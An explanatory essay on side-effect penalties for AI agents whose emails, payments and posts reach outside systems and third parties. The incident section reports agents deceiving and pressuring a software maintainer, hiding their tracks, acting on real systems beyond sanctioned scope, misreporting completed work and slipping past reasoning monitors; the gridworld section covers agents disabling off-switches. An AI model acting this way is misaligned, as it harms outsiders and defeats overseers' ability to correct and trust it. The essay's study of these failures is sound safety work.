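# Side-effect penalties for AI agents whose actions reach outside systems and other people

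## What lies outside an agent's sandbox, and why is it hard to penalise?

A side-effect penalty lowers an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. Researchers developed these penalties in small simulated worlds, typically grids where the agent moves between squares and every object has a known position. Many agents now in use are language models that send email, pay invoices and write to other companies' databases. Much of the effect of those actions occurs on machines the agent cannot inspect, or in the minds of people it never deals with again. It is unclear whether the penalties are meaningful for such effects, and even less clear whether anyone could compute them.

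### Agents, tools and sandboxes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or sending messages. A language model alone only produces text. Software around the model picks out any request to use a tool (a *tool call*) from that text, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. The tool may be a calculator or, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a full desktop environment. Either way, the agent learns about a call's effects only from the results of that call and any later calls.

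A *sandbox* is the set of files, processes and memory that the agent's operator can inspect and return to an earlier condition. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes it as a boundary on what the agent can read, write and modify that makes it feasible to roll back a failed attempt. Rolling back requires a checkpoint, which records the sandbox's condition, and later a restore, which returns the sandbox to that condition. *DeltaBox* (Dong, 2026) describes a way to do both in milliseconds. To checkpoint the files, the system freezes the storage layer the agent has been writing to and adds a new layer on top, so that a restore only has to switch layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the running process and starts a new process from that copy. An agent in such a sandbox could delete all its files without doing lasting harm.

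Restore mechanisms differ in how much they can put back. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, restore the agent's own records, such as its conversation and its progress through the task. The coding assistant Cline can also restore the project's files. E2B, a provider of cloud sandboxes, captures a whole machine, including its running programs. Even on a single laptop, a restore can miss some changes. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, its rewind function covers files the agent edited directly but not files it changed through shell commands. The sandbox therefore includes only what the restore mechanism can put back, which may be much less than the whole computer.

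The *outside world* is everything the agent can affect beyond that edge. Wu and colleagues include remote services, payment systems, mailboxes and users in it. They describe a restored system as a mixture of old state on the agent's side and an outside world that has kept its present state. An *external effect* is a change that an agent's action makes in the outside world. The *release* of an action is the moment it leaves the sandbox and the agent can no longer withdraw it. A *third party* is a person or organisation, other than the agent's user or operator, that the agent affects.

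Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make its side effects worse. ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, documentation for a Google toolkit, explains that the model effectively forgets the removed interactions after a rewind, and that developers must restore any external systems themselves. If an agent is rewound to just before it sent an email, the email is still in the recipient's inbox, but the agent has no memory of sending it and may well send it again. *ACRFence* (2026), a survey of 12 agent frameworks, lists resent emails among the problems CrewAI users have reported, and found no framework that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once.

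### Five kinds of external effect

When an agent sends an email, the receiving server normally answers with the code "250 OK". According to *RFC 5321*, the technical standard for email transport (Klensin, 2008), this means the server has accepted responsibility for delivering the message or passing it on. Delivery can still fail. The server must then send back a failure notice, which may arrive long after the agent has finished its task. There may also be no notice, since Klensin acknowledges that operators drop some mail without telling the sender, though he calls this extremely dangerous. An agent that receives no notice therefore cannot tell whether its message was delivered or lost. It also cannot control how the recipient's mail provider handles and filters the message, or whom the recipient forwards it to.

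When an agent publishes a post, it gets back a web address where it can see its own text and perhaps a count of views or replies, but it cannot see most of the readers. The platform controls who comes across the post and for how long, and readers control any copies they make. If the agent deletes the post an hour later, it removes the original but not the screenshots.

A payment returns a status such as "pending" or "completed", and the agent may be able to check the balance of the account it paid from. Banks and payment companies control settlement, after which the payee has the money. A refund is a second transaction that somebody else has to agree to or carry out. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state from one task to the next, groups payments with sent messages and records created in external systems. According to the survey, these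 often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them.

Writing to a remote service, such as creating a customer record or renting a cloud server, can be the most transparent of the five. The service may return the new record and let the agent query it afterwards. But it may instead return only "202 Accepted", a standard web reply. Under the rules reproduced in *Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia*, a request that gets this reply may or may not eventually take effect, and the service has no facility for sending a later status. The reply can also get lost, leaving the agent with only an error message even though the record exists. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark called UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost acknowledgment duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. Once the record exists, the service's provider controls what happens to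 it, including which other systems receive it.

The last kind of effect is another person's response. When an agent tells a supplier that a delivery is late, the supplier's clerk may ring the warehouse, take offence or do nothing. The agent sees a reply only if the clerk writes one. Hansen and Melnikov (2017) define email read receipts in *RFC 8098* and acknowledge that they prove little. A receipt marked "displayed" means that a mail program showed the message to someone reading the mailbox, but it does not guarantee that this person read or understood it. The recipient's software may silently ignore the request for a receipt, and anyone can forge one as easily as an ordinary email. Even a genuine receipt does not show what the clerk now believes about the customer or will do about it next week.

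Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents running on its models and classed 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Its model Claude classified each call using only that call's context, and often could not tell a real action from a simulated one. The figure is also a share of calls, and a share of jobs might be more useful. A coding session with 200 file edits and one email would count as about 0.5% irreversible, even if the email mattered far more than the edits.

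### Unseen, irreversible, unmodelled

An agent's effects on people and systems outside its sandbox can present three difficulties. The agent may not see the effect. It may have no way to restore what was there before. The effect may also depend on people or processes that the agent has no model of, so it cannot predict what its action will lead to even when it can observe the result. Each difficulty can occur without the other two.

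Suppose an agent is allowed to operate a switch on a remote test service that nobody else uses, but not to read the switch's position. The service drops some "on" requests when it is busy, always carries out "off" requests, and never replies. After sending "on", the agent does not know whether the switch is on. The agent fully understands how the switch works and can restore the earlier condition either way by sending "off", so the only problem is that it cannot observe the effect of its action.

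Suppose the agent permanently deletes the only copy of an archive from a storage service. The service confirms the deletion and a fresh listing shows that the archive is gone, so the agent can see exactly what it did. It could also have predicted this result exactly, but it cannot get the archive back.

The remaining case, an effect that is hard to predict but easy to reverse, needs a more contrived example. Suppose an agent sets prices in a trial market against another company's pricing program. All prices are visible, and any participant can press a button that resets the whole market, including the other program's memory, to its opening state. The agent doesn't know how the other program will react to a price cut, so it can't allow for the reaction beforehand, but it can observe the reaction and then undo it. The rival in this example has to be a program because people can't be reset.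 They remember what they reacted to, so an effect that runs through people is usually hard to reverse as well as hard to predict.

An email to a customer has all three difficulties at once, which is probably why people treat them as one problem. However, they call for different remedies. An agent that cannot see an effect might be given a way to check on it, but that would not help with the deleted archive, where the agent already sees everything. When an effect cannot be reversed, the usual substitute is *compensation*, a new action such as a refund or a correction that offsets the effect without erasing it. A rented cloud server is an easy case. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) points out that restoring local files does not switch the server off, so the rollback software has to send the provider a separate request to terminate it. Rollback mechanisms of any kind are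 rare, exposed in only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined.

### The vase, and the terms of the problem

The standard example of a side effect is a broken vase. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an agent has to get from one point to another as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward depends only on speed, so the agent walks through the vase. The designer could add a rule about vases, but would then need one for every other object in the building. A side-effect penalty is meant to avoid this by penalising the disruption itself, whatever the object. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the reward for saving a few steps. The paper also describes an agent that has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Here the reward for the omelette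 should outweigh the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues therefore prefer a penalty to a flat ban on irreversible actions, which would stop the agent from making the omelette at all.

Of the three difficulties, the vase example involves only irreversibility, because the agent can see the broken pieces and knows that walking into a vase breaks it.

Most of this work models the agent's task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At every step the agent observes the full current state without error and chooses an action. The next state depends only on the current state and that action, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

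A *partially observable* Markov decision process keeps all of this, but the agent can't see the state. Instead, it receives an observation whose probability depends on the state and the action just taken. Two different states can produce the same observation, so remembering earlier observations and actions can help the agent tell them apart.

Suppose an agent sends a payment request and the connection drops. The *state* is how the world actually is, including whether the money has moved. The *observation* is what the agent sees of the state, here an error message. The *history* is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far, from the invoice it opened to the error. Its *belief* is the probabilities it assigns to the possible states, say 60% that the money has moved and 40% that it has not. The two possible states are *observation-equivalent*, meaning that they give the agent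 the same evidence, at least until something later, such as a bank statement, distinguishes them.

A penalty also needs a *baseline* to compare the result with, usually the situation that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as a special action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. In a simulated grid, a designer who knows the rules can work out what would have happened. Outside the sandbox, the baseline is as hard to know as the result. For example, the clerk might have noticed the delay even if the agent had not written to the supplier.

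The rest of the argument concerns penalties that measure the difference from the baseline by *reachability*, meaning how surely, and in some versions how soon, the agent could still bring about a given state from its current one. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, so it is penalised. The same measure is hard to apply when a payment returns an error message that doesn't show whether the money moved. If the money has not moved, the agent can still leave the payee unpaid, so the penalty should be zero. If it has moved, even a refund cannot restore a history in which the payee never had it, so the penalty should be more than zero. The agent sees the same message in both cases.

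In a simulation, the designer could look up the true state and penalise the agent for its effects, even if the agent could not observe them. When an agent sends an email, publishes a post or makes a payment, there may be nobody who can look up the whole state, because the bank has one part, the mail provider has another, and a clerk remembers a third and may never mention it. It is unclear whether a penalty based on which states remain reachable can be defined at all for effects that the agent cannot see.

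## What have agents done to outsiders, and how did it come to light?

Most of the well-documented cases come from two settings. In one, a non-profit gave agents their own email accounts and published what they did. In the other, AI companies and a government institute tested agents' hacking skills and then discovered that some had acted on real systems. There are fewer reports from ordinary users, and the evidence for them is weaker.

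### Emails from the AI Village

In the AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, agents that each have their own computer and internet access share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. One goal in 2025 was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the agents running on Claude models then emailed charities to promote it. For another goal, creating a popular daily puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

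According to Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, four of these agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and most of the emails contained factual errors. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025), quotes an earlier version of Tekofsky's account, in which the agents sent about 300 emails. Even the operator, with full access to the agents' records, at first gave a figure that included many emails nobody could have received.

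Only one charity answered, Heifer International, where one representative turned down the Opus agent and another turned down an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Sonnet agent reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and it told the other agents that this was "social proof". Over dozens of emails the claim grew, until the Opus agent was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. The Opus agent's memory contained both the refusal and the claim about social proof, so it had the information to catch the error. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' reasoning, and suggests that the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

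The project's staff found these errors by reading the emails and comparing them with the agents' memories. Tekofsky reports no complaint from a charity or a journalist. If a recipient now wrongly believes that Heifer uses the tool, that is also an external effect, but it would not appear in the agents' records. In another task, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up Instagram and Google pages for its online store, but a fan wrote in to say that none of this had happened.

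On 22 December 2025 the project gave its ten agents a new goal of doing as many acts of kindness as they could. An act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the person appreciated it (AI Digest, *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025). The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails, many of them to programmers, including Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go. Willison recovered the log of the email to Pike from the project's public data. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, noted that it had clicked "Send", that Gmail had displayed "Message sent", and that the Sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. It then marked the act as complete, although none of these checks could show whether Pike appreciated the email.

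Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky and wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained to the agents directly. AI Digest also has a summary of the week by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. According to the summary, there had been 157 acts by Christmas Day and one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business.

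On 26 December Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. He then extended the ban to proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In a reply that Willison reprints, Binksmith concedes that the project should probably have made the change when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty. The staff had published an account of those emails, including the errors in them, on 21 November, but the project changed the rule only after recipients complained.

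The email to Pike seems to have been accurate, so checking the agents' claims would not have prevented his complaint. Willison argues that the agents' mistakes were never the main problem, and that the project should not have let them write to strangers without a human reviewing each email. Binksmith thought the emails probably wasted very little of anyone's time. That may well be right, but Pike was not angry about lost time. A designer who wanted to penalize an agent for an unwanted email would have to decide whether the penalty should cover only the seconds it takes to delete the email or the recipient's anger as well, and the agent can't observe either.

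### Security tests that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before and after their release. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in a simulated network. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

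In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It sent messages and files to real people, some of them harmful, and invented several identities to pressure the person who approves changes to the project. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so anyone who relied on the public record after that would have seen the edited version.

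UK AISI found out on 28 July 2026, about three days after the behaviour began, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The team noticed this through general security monitoring, as nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests themselves. Some outsiders had become suspicious on their own. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

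The institute stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but staff had to work with GitHub to take down what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted. Although each run had its own isolated machine, some of this material had already affected other runs. One agent had left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts.

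Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which agents had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The agents were told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet, and they gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

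Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data and deleted records. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but still assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 released a harmful software package to a public repository. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company the agent had not known existed. The agent could see automated scanners installing the package, but took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

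A third model, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real. This may have been luck, because the model continued the attack most of the time when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript.

None of the affected organisations had reported the incidents, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its own models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents, the earliest from April. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an automated first stage to select 9.2 million for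 Claude to review, and found no other cases as severe.

In July, Anthropic accepted, largely because of the agents' written reasoning, that they had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In its September assessment, Anthropic (2026) calls this conclusion too strong. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. The researchers also reran the model from points in the middle of the incident with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the system was real made the model more willing to admit that it might do harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

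So the real internet and a simulated one were not observation-equivalent for this agent. It had evidence that distinguished them but discounted it in favour of continuing the task. If a penalty relies on the agent's own view of where its actions land, an agent that has convinced itself that everything is inside the sandbox would incur no penalty. Anthropic found a similar failure in monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning misled them too. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

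All of these agents were doing hacking exercises with safeguards removed, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are better evidence of how long agents' effects on outsiders can go unnoticed than of how often they happen.

### Two everyday cases

An Australian man named Andrew asked his AI agent, built with the open-source software OpenClaw and running on Claude, to book him into a popular gym class. When he was fourth on the waitlist for one class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, which retells a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, the agent answered that it had already removed the person in first place while testing what it could do, which moved Andrew up to third. He told it to undo the change, and it replied that it couldn't, because the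 booking software let it remove another customer but not add one, so the stranger would have to rejoin at the back.

Accounts differ on how far Andrew had prompted the removal. The Next Web reports that it happened before he asked about the waitlist. The notice from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), describes it as a way of doing what he had requested, though he had not explicitly approved it. The agency relies on ABC's report, and the booking company declined to discuss the matter, so the evidence is largely Andrew's account and the messages he received.

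If the account is right, this is the incident that most resembles the broken vase. The agent could see exactly what it had done, but it could not put the stranger back at the head of the list. It apparently discovered this only when Andrew asked it to reverse the change. Andrew learned of the removal from the agent, but nobody appears to have told the stranger.

An agent can also harm someone by publishing a post. Notebookcheck's *Revenge of the AI* reports that another agent built on OpenClaw proposed changes to a software project, and that a volunteer developer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected them. The agent then reportedly published a blog post attacking him that included several fabricated allegations.

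### What safety tests cover, and which cases stay unknown

A test that scored only the user's result would have counted the gym agent as a partial success, because Andrew moved up a place. Agent safety tests probably cover harm to the user more than harm to third parties, but there appears to be no published count that would settle this. Two reviews from 2026 offer indirect evidence.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, describe a "single-user assumption" in the design of assistants. The standard chat format has a single role for human input, and training on human preferences commonly reduces feedback to one overall score, which leaves no place for several people with different aims. The researchers looked for studies in which an assistant built for one user came to involve somebody else. They screened 3,470 database records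 and included 58 studies, ten of which came from supplementary searches. The search terms were deliberately broad and each study had to trace a specific risk to the other person's involvement, so the small number does not directly measure neglect of the subject. The 58 studies also cover more than agents acting on strangers, including families who share one assistant and people whose information an assistant picks up.

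The other review, in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), covers 27 papers on how agents fail. Safety and security was one of the five areas searched, but it was the main subject of only two papers, compared with six on errors in calling tools. This too is weak evidence about the field, because the review included only papers that analysed errors in detail or checked whether a benchmark measures what it should. Other safety research would not have qualified.

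Anthropic acknowledges that it found no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release checks. It says it had never run a security exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. UK AISI acknowledges that it had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

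Anthropic has since built tests of this kind. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This makes harm to third parties difficult to measure, because the test needs outsiders who seem real to the agent, but using real ones would be wrong, and a capable model may be able to tell the difference.

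The main incidents here came to light because an outsider complained or an operator looked, except in the gym case, where the agent reported itself. These incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents harm outsiders. The institute's 10 runs out of 122 give a rate, but only for a hard hacking task with filters off and, in some runs, faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. Anthropic's much larger search covered material such as its own evaluations and training runs, so it provides little evidence about agents that customers use.

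The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. Pike, van Rossum and Abramov are prominent programmers, and people notice when they complain. A charity worker who receives a false claim about Heifer will probably delete the email or believe it, and either way the operator hears nothing.

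## How do reachability and attainable-utility penalties score an action?

In a simulated grid, a designer can see what the agent did without waiting for a complaint, and can use relative reachability or attainable utility to calculate an exact penalty for it. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand for an agent with one file and one message.

### The total reward

Krakovna and colleagues subtract the penalty from the task reward at every step. An agent that takes action a in state s receives

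r(s, a) − β · d(current state; baseline state)

Here r is the task reward, the current state is the one the action led to, and d measures how far that state deviates from the baseline. The weight β converts deviation into units of reward. Suppose walking around a vase reduces the task reward by 2 points, making an omelette adds 50, and d is 0.25 for either a broken vase or the broken eggs. With any β between 8 and 200, the agent walks around the vase and still makes the omelette.

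The designer can choose the baseline and the measure d separately, and a poor choice of either can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

### Four ways of measuring deviation, from crude to rich

The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γ^N

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under that policy, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can reach y with certainty in three steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability R is about 0.97. If it can never reach y, R is 0. When γ is 1, speed doesn't matter, and R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

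The crudest penalty is *unreachability*, 1 − R(current; baseline), which measures only whether the agent could still reach the baseline state. In a gridworld called Box, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can take the short route and push the box down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where it remains movable. Neither push is strictly reversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up standing on the other side of it. Unreachability is therefore 1, its maximum, for both pushes, and the agent takes the short route. The penalty would also be 1 whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred.

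*Relative reachability* looks at all the states the agent could get to, instead of only the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. For each state, the formula subtracts the reachability the agent has now from the reachability it would have had from the baseline. It ignores gains and averages the losses. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so pushing it there gets a larger penalty than pushing it to the right.

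*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) have the designer supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for things the agent might have been asked to do instead. For each one, V(s) is the highest discounted total the agent could collect from state s if that reward were its only aim. Krakovna and colleagues write the penalty as

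d = (1/n) Σ |V(baseline) − V(current)|

where n is the number of auxiliary rewards. The original version compares the value of acting with the value of doing nothing, adds up the differences, and divides by a scale, which in the experiments was the total the agent could attain by doing nothing first. The scale stops the penalty from depending on the units of the rewards.

The rationale for the attainable-utility penalty is that designers often get the reward wrong and correct it later. An agent that has kept its ability to pursue many other goals has probably kept its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody included that goal among the auxiliary rewards. Relative reachability is close to a special case of this penalty, with one auxiliary reward for each state and only the losses counted.

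Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses because of shutdown. An agent that expects to be switched off can attain almost nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize the agent for doing this.

### One file and one message

Suppose an agent can edit a file, restore it to the original version, and send one message that it cannot unsend. The file is either original or edited, and the message is either unsent or sent, which makes four states. The agent starts with the original file and the message unsent. With γ = 1, reachability is 1 for a state the agent can still get to and 0 for one it can't.

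| State to be reached | After doing nothing | After editing the file | After sending the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file, unsent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edited file, unsent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original file, sent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edited file, sent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 0 | (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 |

Editing the file has no penalty because the agent can restore it and still reach any of the four states. Sending the message makes two of those states permanently unreachable, so its penalty is 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues calculate the same penalty for breaking one vase in an example with two.

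If γ is 0.99, the edit also gets a small penalty, because restoring the file takes a step. The penalties become (1 − γ²)/4, or about 0.005, for the edit and (1 + γ)/4, or about 0.498, for the message. The penalty for sending the message is then exactly 100 times the penalty for the edit, which seems a sensible ranking.

The 0.5 depends on how the designer lists the possible states. Suppose the designer describes the same message in more detail, with nine possible wordings. There are now 20 states, because the message is either unsent or sent in one of nine versions, and the file is in one of two conditions. The agent can reach all 20 before sending the message but only two afterwards, so the penalty is 18/20, or 0.9. This is nearly double the earlier penalty for the same action. A birthday greeting and a false accusation also receive the same penalty, unless the designer has included states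 that depend on what the message says.

### What to compare the result with

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a gridworld called Sushi, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't get back to any state in which the dish exists. The starting-state baseline penalises the agent for that loss even though the agent didn't cause it, so the agent knocks the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference*. An agent looking after a shared mailbox under the same baseline would have a reason to stop its colleagues from sending their own emails.

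The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates a different problem in the Vase gridworld, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so once the agent rescues it, the world differs from the baseline and the agent is penalized at every later step. The agent can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. A booking agent might similarly reserve a hotel room, collect the reward for the reservation, and cancel it.

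Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent this. It compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken the same actions up to the previous step and then done nothing. The agent is penalized for each action only once, when it acts. Putting the vase back later doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent leaves it on the floor.

If a penalty is never refunded, it gives the agent no reason to prevent harm it has already been penalized for. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty stays the same whether or not it then closes the door.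 A penalty that also counts gains would probably be higher if the agent closed the door than if it left it open, because closing it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. Similarly, an agent that had emailed a customer the wrong price would get no reduction in its penalty for sending a correction.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is an unsolved problem. They discuss a later proposal by Krakovna to return to the inaction baseline and reward every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent never gains by undoing the task. They object, among other things, that the agent would keep receiving rewards after finishing, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

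### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects if the designer compares only the two immediate states. Suppose an agent puts an intact vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still intact, so the measured change is small. By the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. An email scheduled for tomorrow morning would escape the penalty in the same way. Right after scheduling it, the agent can still cancel, and tomorrow the email goes out even if the agent does nothing.

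The remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The designer simulates doing nothing for many steps from both the current state and the baseline state, then compares the two futures. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalized for the breakage as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, giving later steps less weight.

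The difference can be large. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that has two steps to disable an off-switch, with staying switched on as the only auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch at the first step gets a penalty of only 1 under the immediate comparison, because an agent that did nothing could still disable it at the next step. Comparing with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the discount factor γ = 0.996 used in their experiments.

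### What happened in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes in each gridworld with each combination of baseline and measure, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that 1 stands for the behaviour the designer wants and 0 for the bad behaviour the gridworld tests for.

| Gridworld | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
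|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Agent takes the sushi under relative reachability and attainable utility | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent leaves the sushi alone |
| Vase | Agent keeps the vase safe | Agent puts the vase back under five of eight versions | Agent keeps the vase safe |
| Box | Agent wedges the box under unreachability only | Agent wedges the box under unreachability only | Agent wedges the box under unreachability only |

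Relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in all three with the stepwise baseline. Relative reachability also did well with the plain inaction baseline, provided that γ was 1 and the penalty counted only losses. That version doesn't penalize taking the vase off the belt, because the agent could always put it back, so the agent has nothing to offset.

Sushi and Vase test whether a penalty makes an agent do worse than it would with none. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, while the bad combinations scored 0. The better combinations raised the Sushi score to nearly 1, but a penalty made a large improvement only in Box, where it raised the score from 0 to nearly 1. The experiments are therefore decent evidence about which designs to avoid, but rather weak evidence that the remaining ones prevent side effects.

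The choice of β is also somewhat suspect. The researchers tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer really wanted, which the agent never saw. A designer who had such a measure for emails and payments could train the agent on it directly. Turner and colleagues suggest the more practical method of starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent begins to do its task. This works only if the agent becomes useful before the penalty is light enough to allow side effects.

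In a fourth test, the agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode early. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to disable the switch when they penalized only losses, and to leave it alone when they penalized gains too. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hinder changes that people want.

Turner and colleagues tested the penalties in five gridworlds of their own, using 30 random auxiliary rewards. Attainable utility with the stepwise baseline and rollouts passed all five. Relative reachability, in its older form with the inaction baseline, failed the off-switch and vase tests. These results give little evidence about whether states or goals make the better measure, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used the same baseline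 and counted gains. It is more surprising that random goals work at all. In one gridworld, five were enough to prevent the side effect, which suggests that in small worlds an action that damages one goal usually damages many. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to larger simulated worlds and used a single randomly generated reward.

### Three hundred messages

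None of these gridworlds tests what happens when an agent repeats an irreversible action. Suppose the agent can send one message to each of N people and can't unsend any. Each message is either unsent or sent, so there are 2^N states. The agent can reach all of them at the start, and each message it sends halves the number it can still reach.

After n − 1 messages the agent can still get to 2^(N−n+1) states, and after the nth it can get to 2^(N−n). Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for the nth message is the difference divided by the total:

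(2^(N−n+1) − 2^(N−n)) / 2^N = 2^−n

The first message adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. The total for 300 messages is 1 − 2^−300, which is less than twice the penalty for the first. The agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and the penalty for that campaign would have been only a little higher than for two or three emails.

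There is no β at which the agent sends the first message but not the later ones. If each message earns the agent one point, it sends the first only if β is below 2. The second message then costs less than half a point and the third less than a quarter, so each later message is more profitable than the first. To make the tenth message unprofitable, β would have to exceed 1,024, and the first message would then cost more than 500 points.

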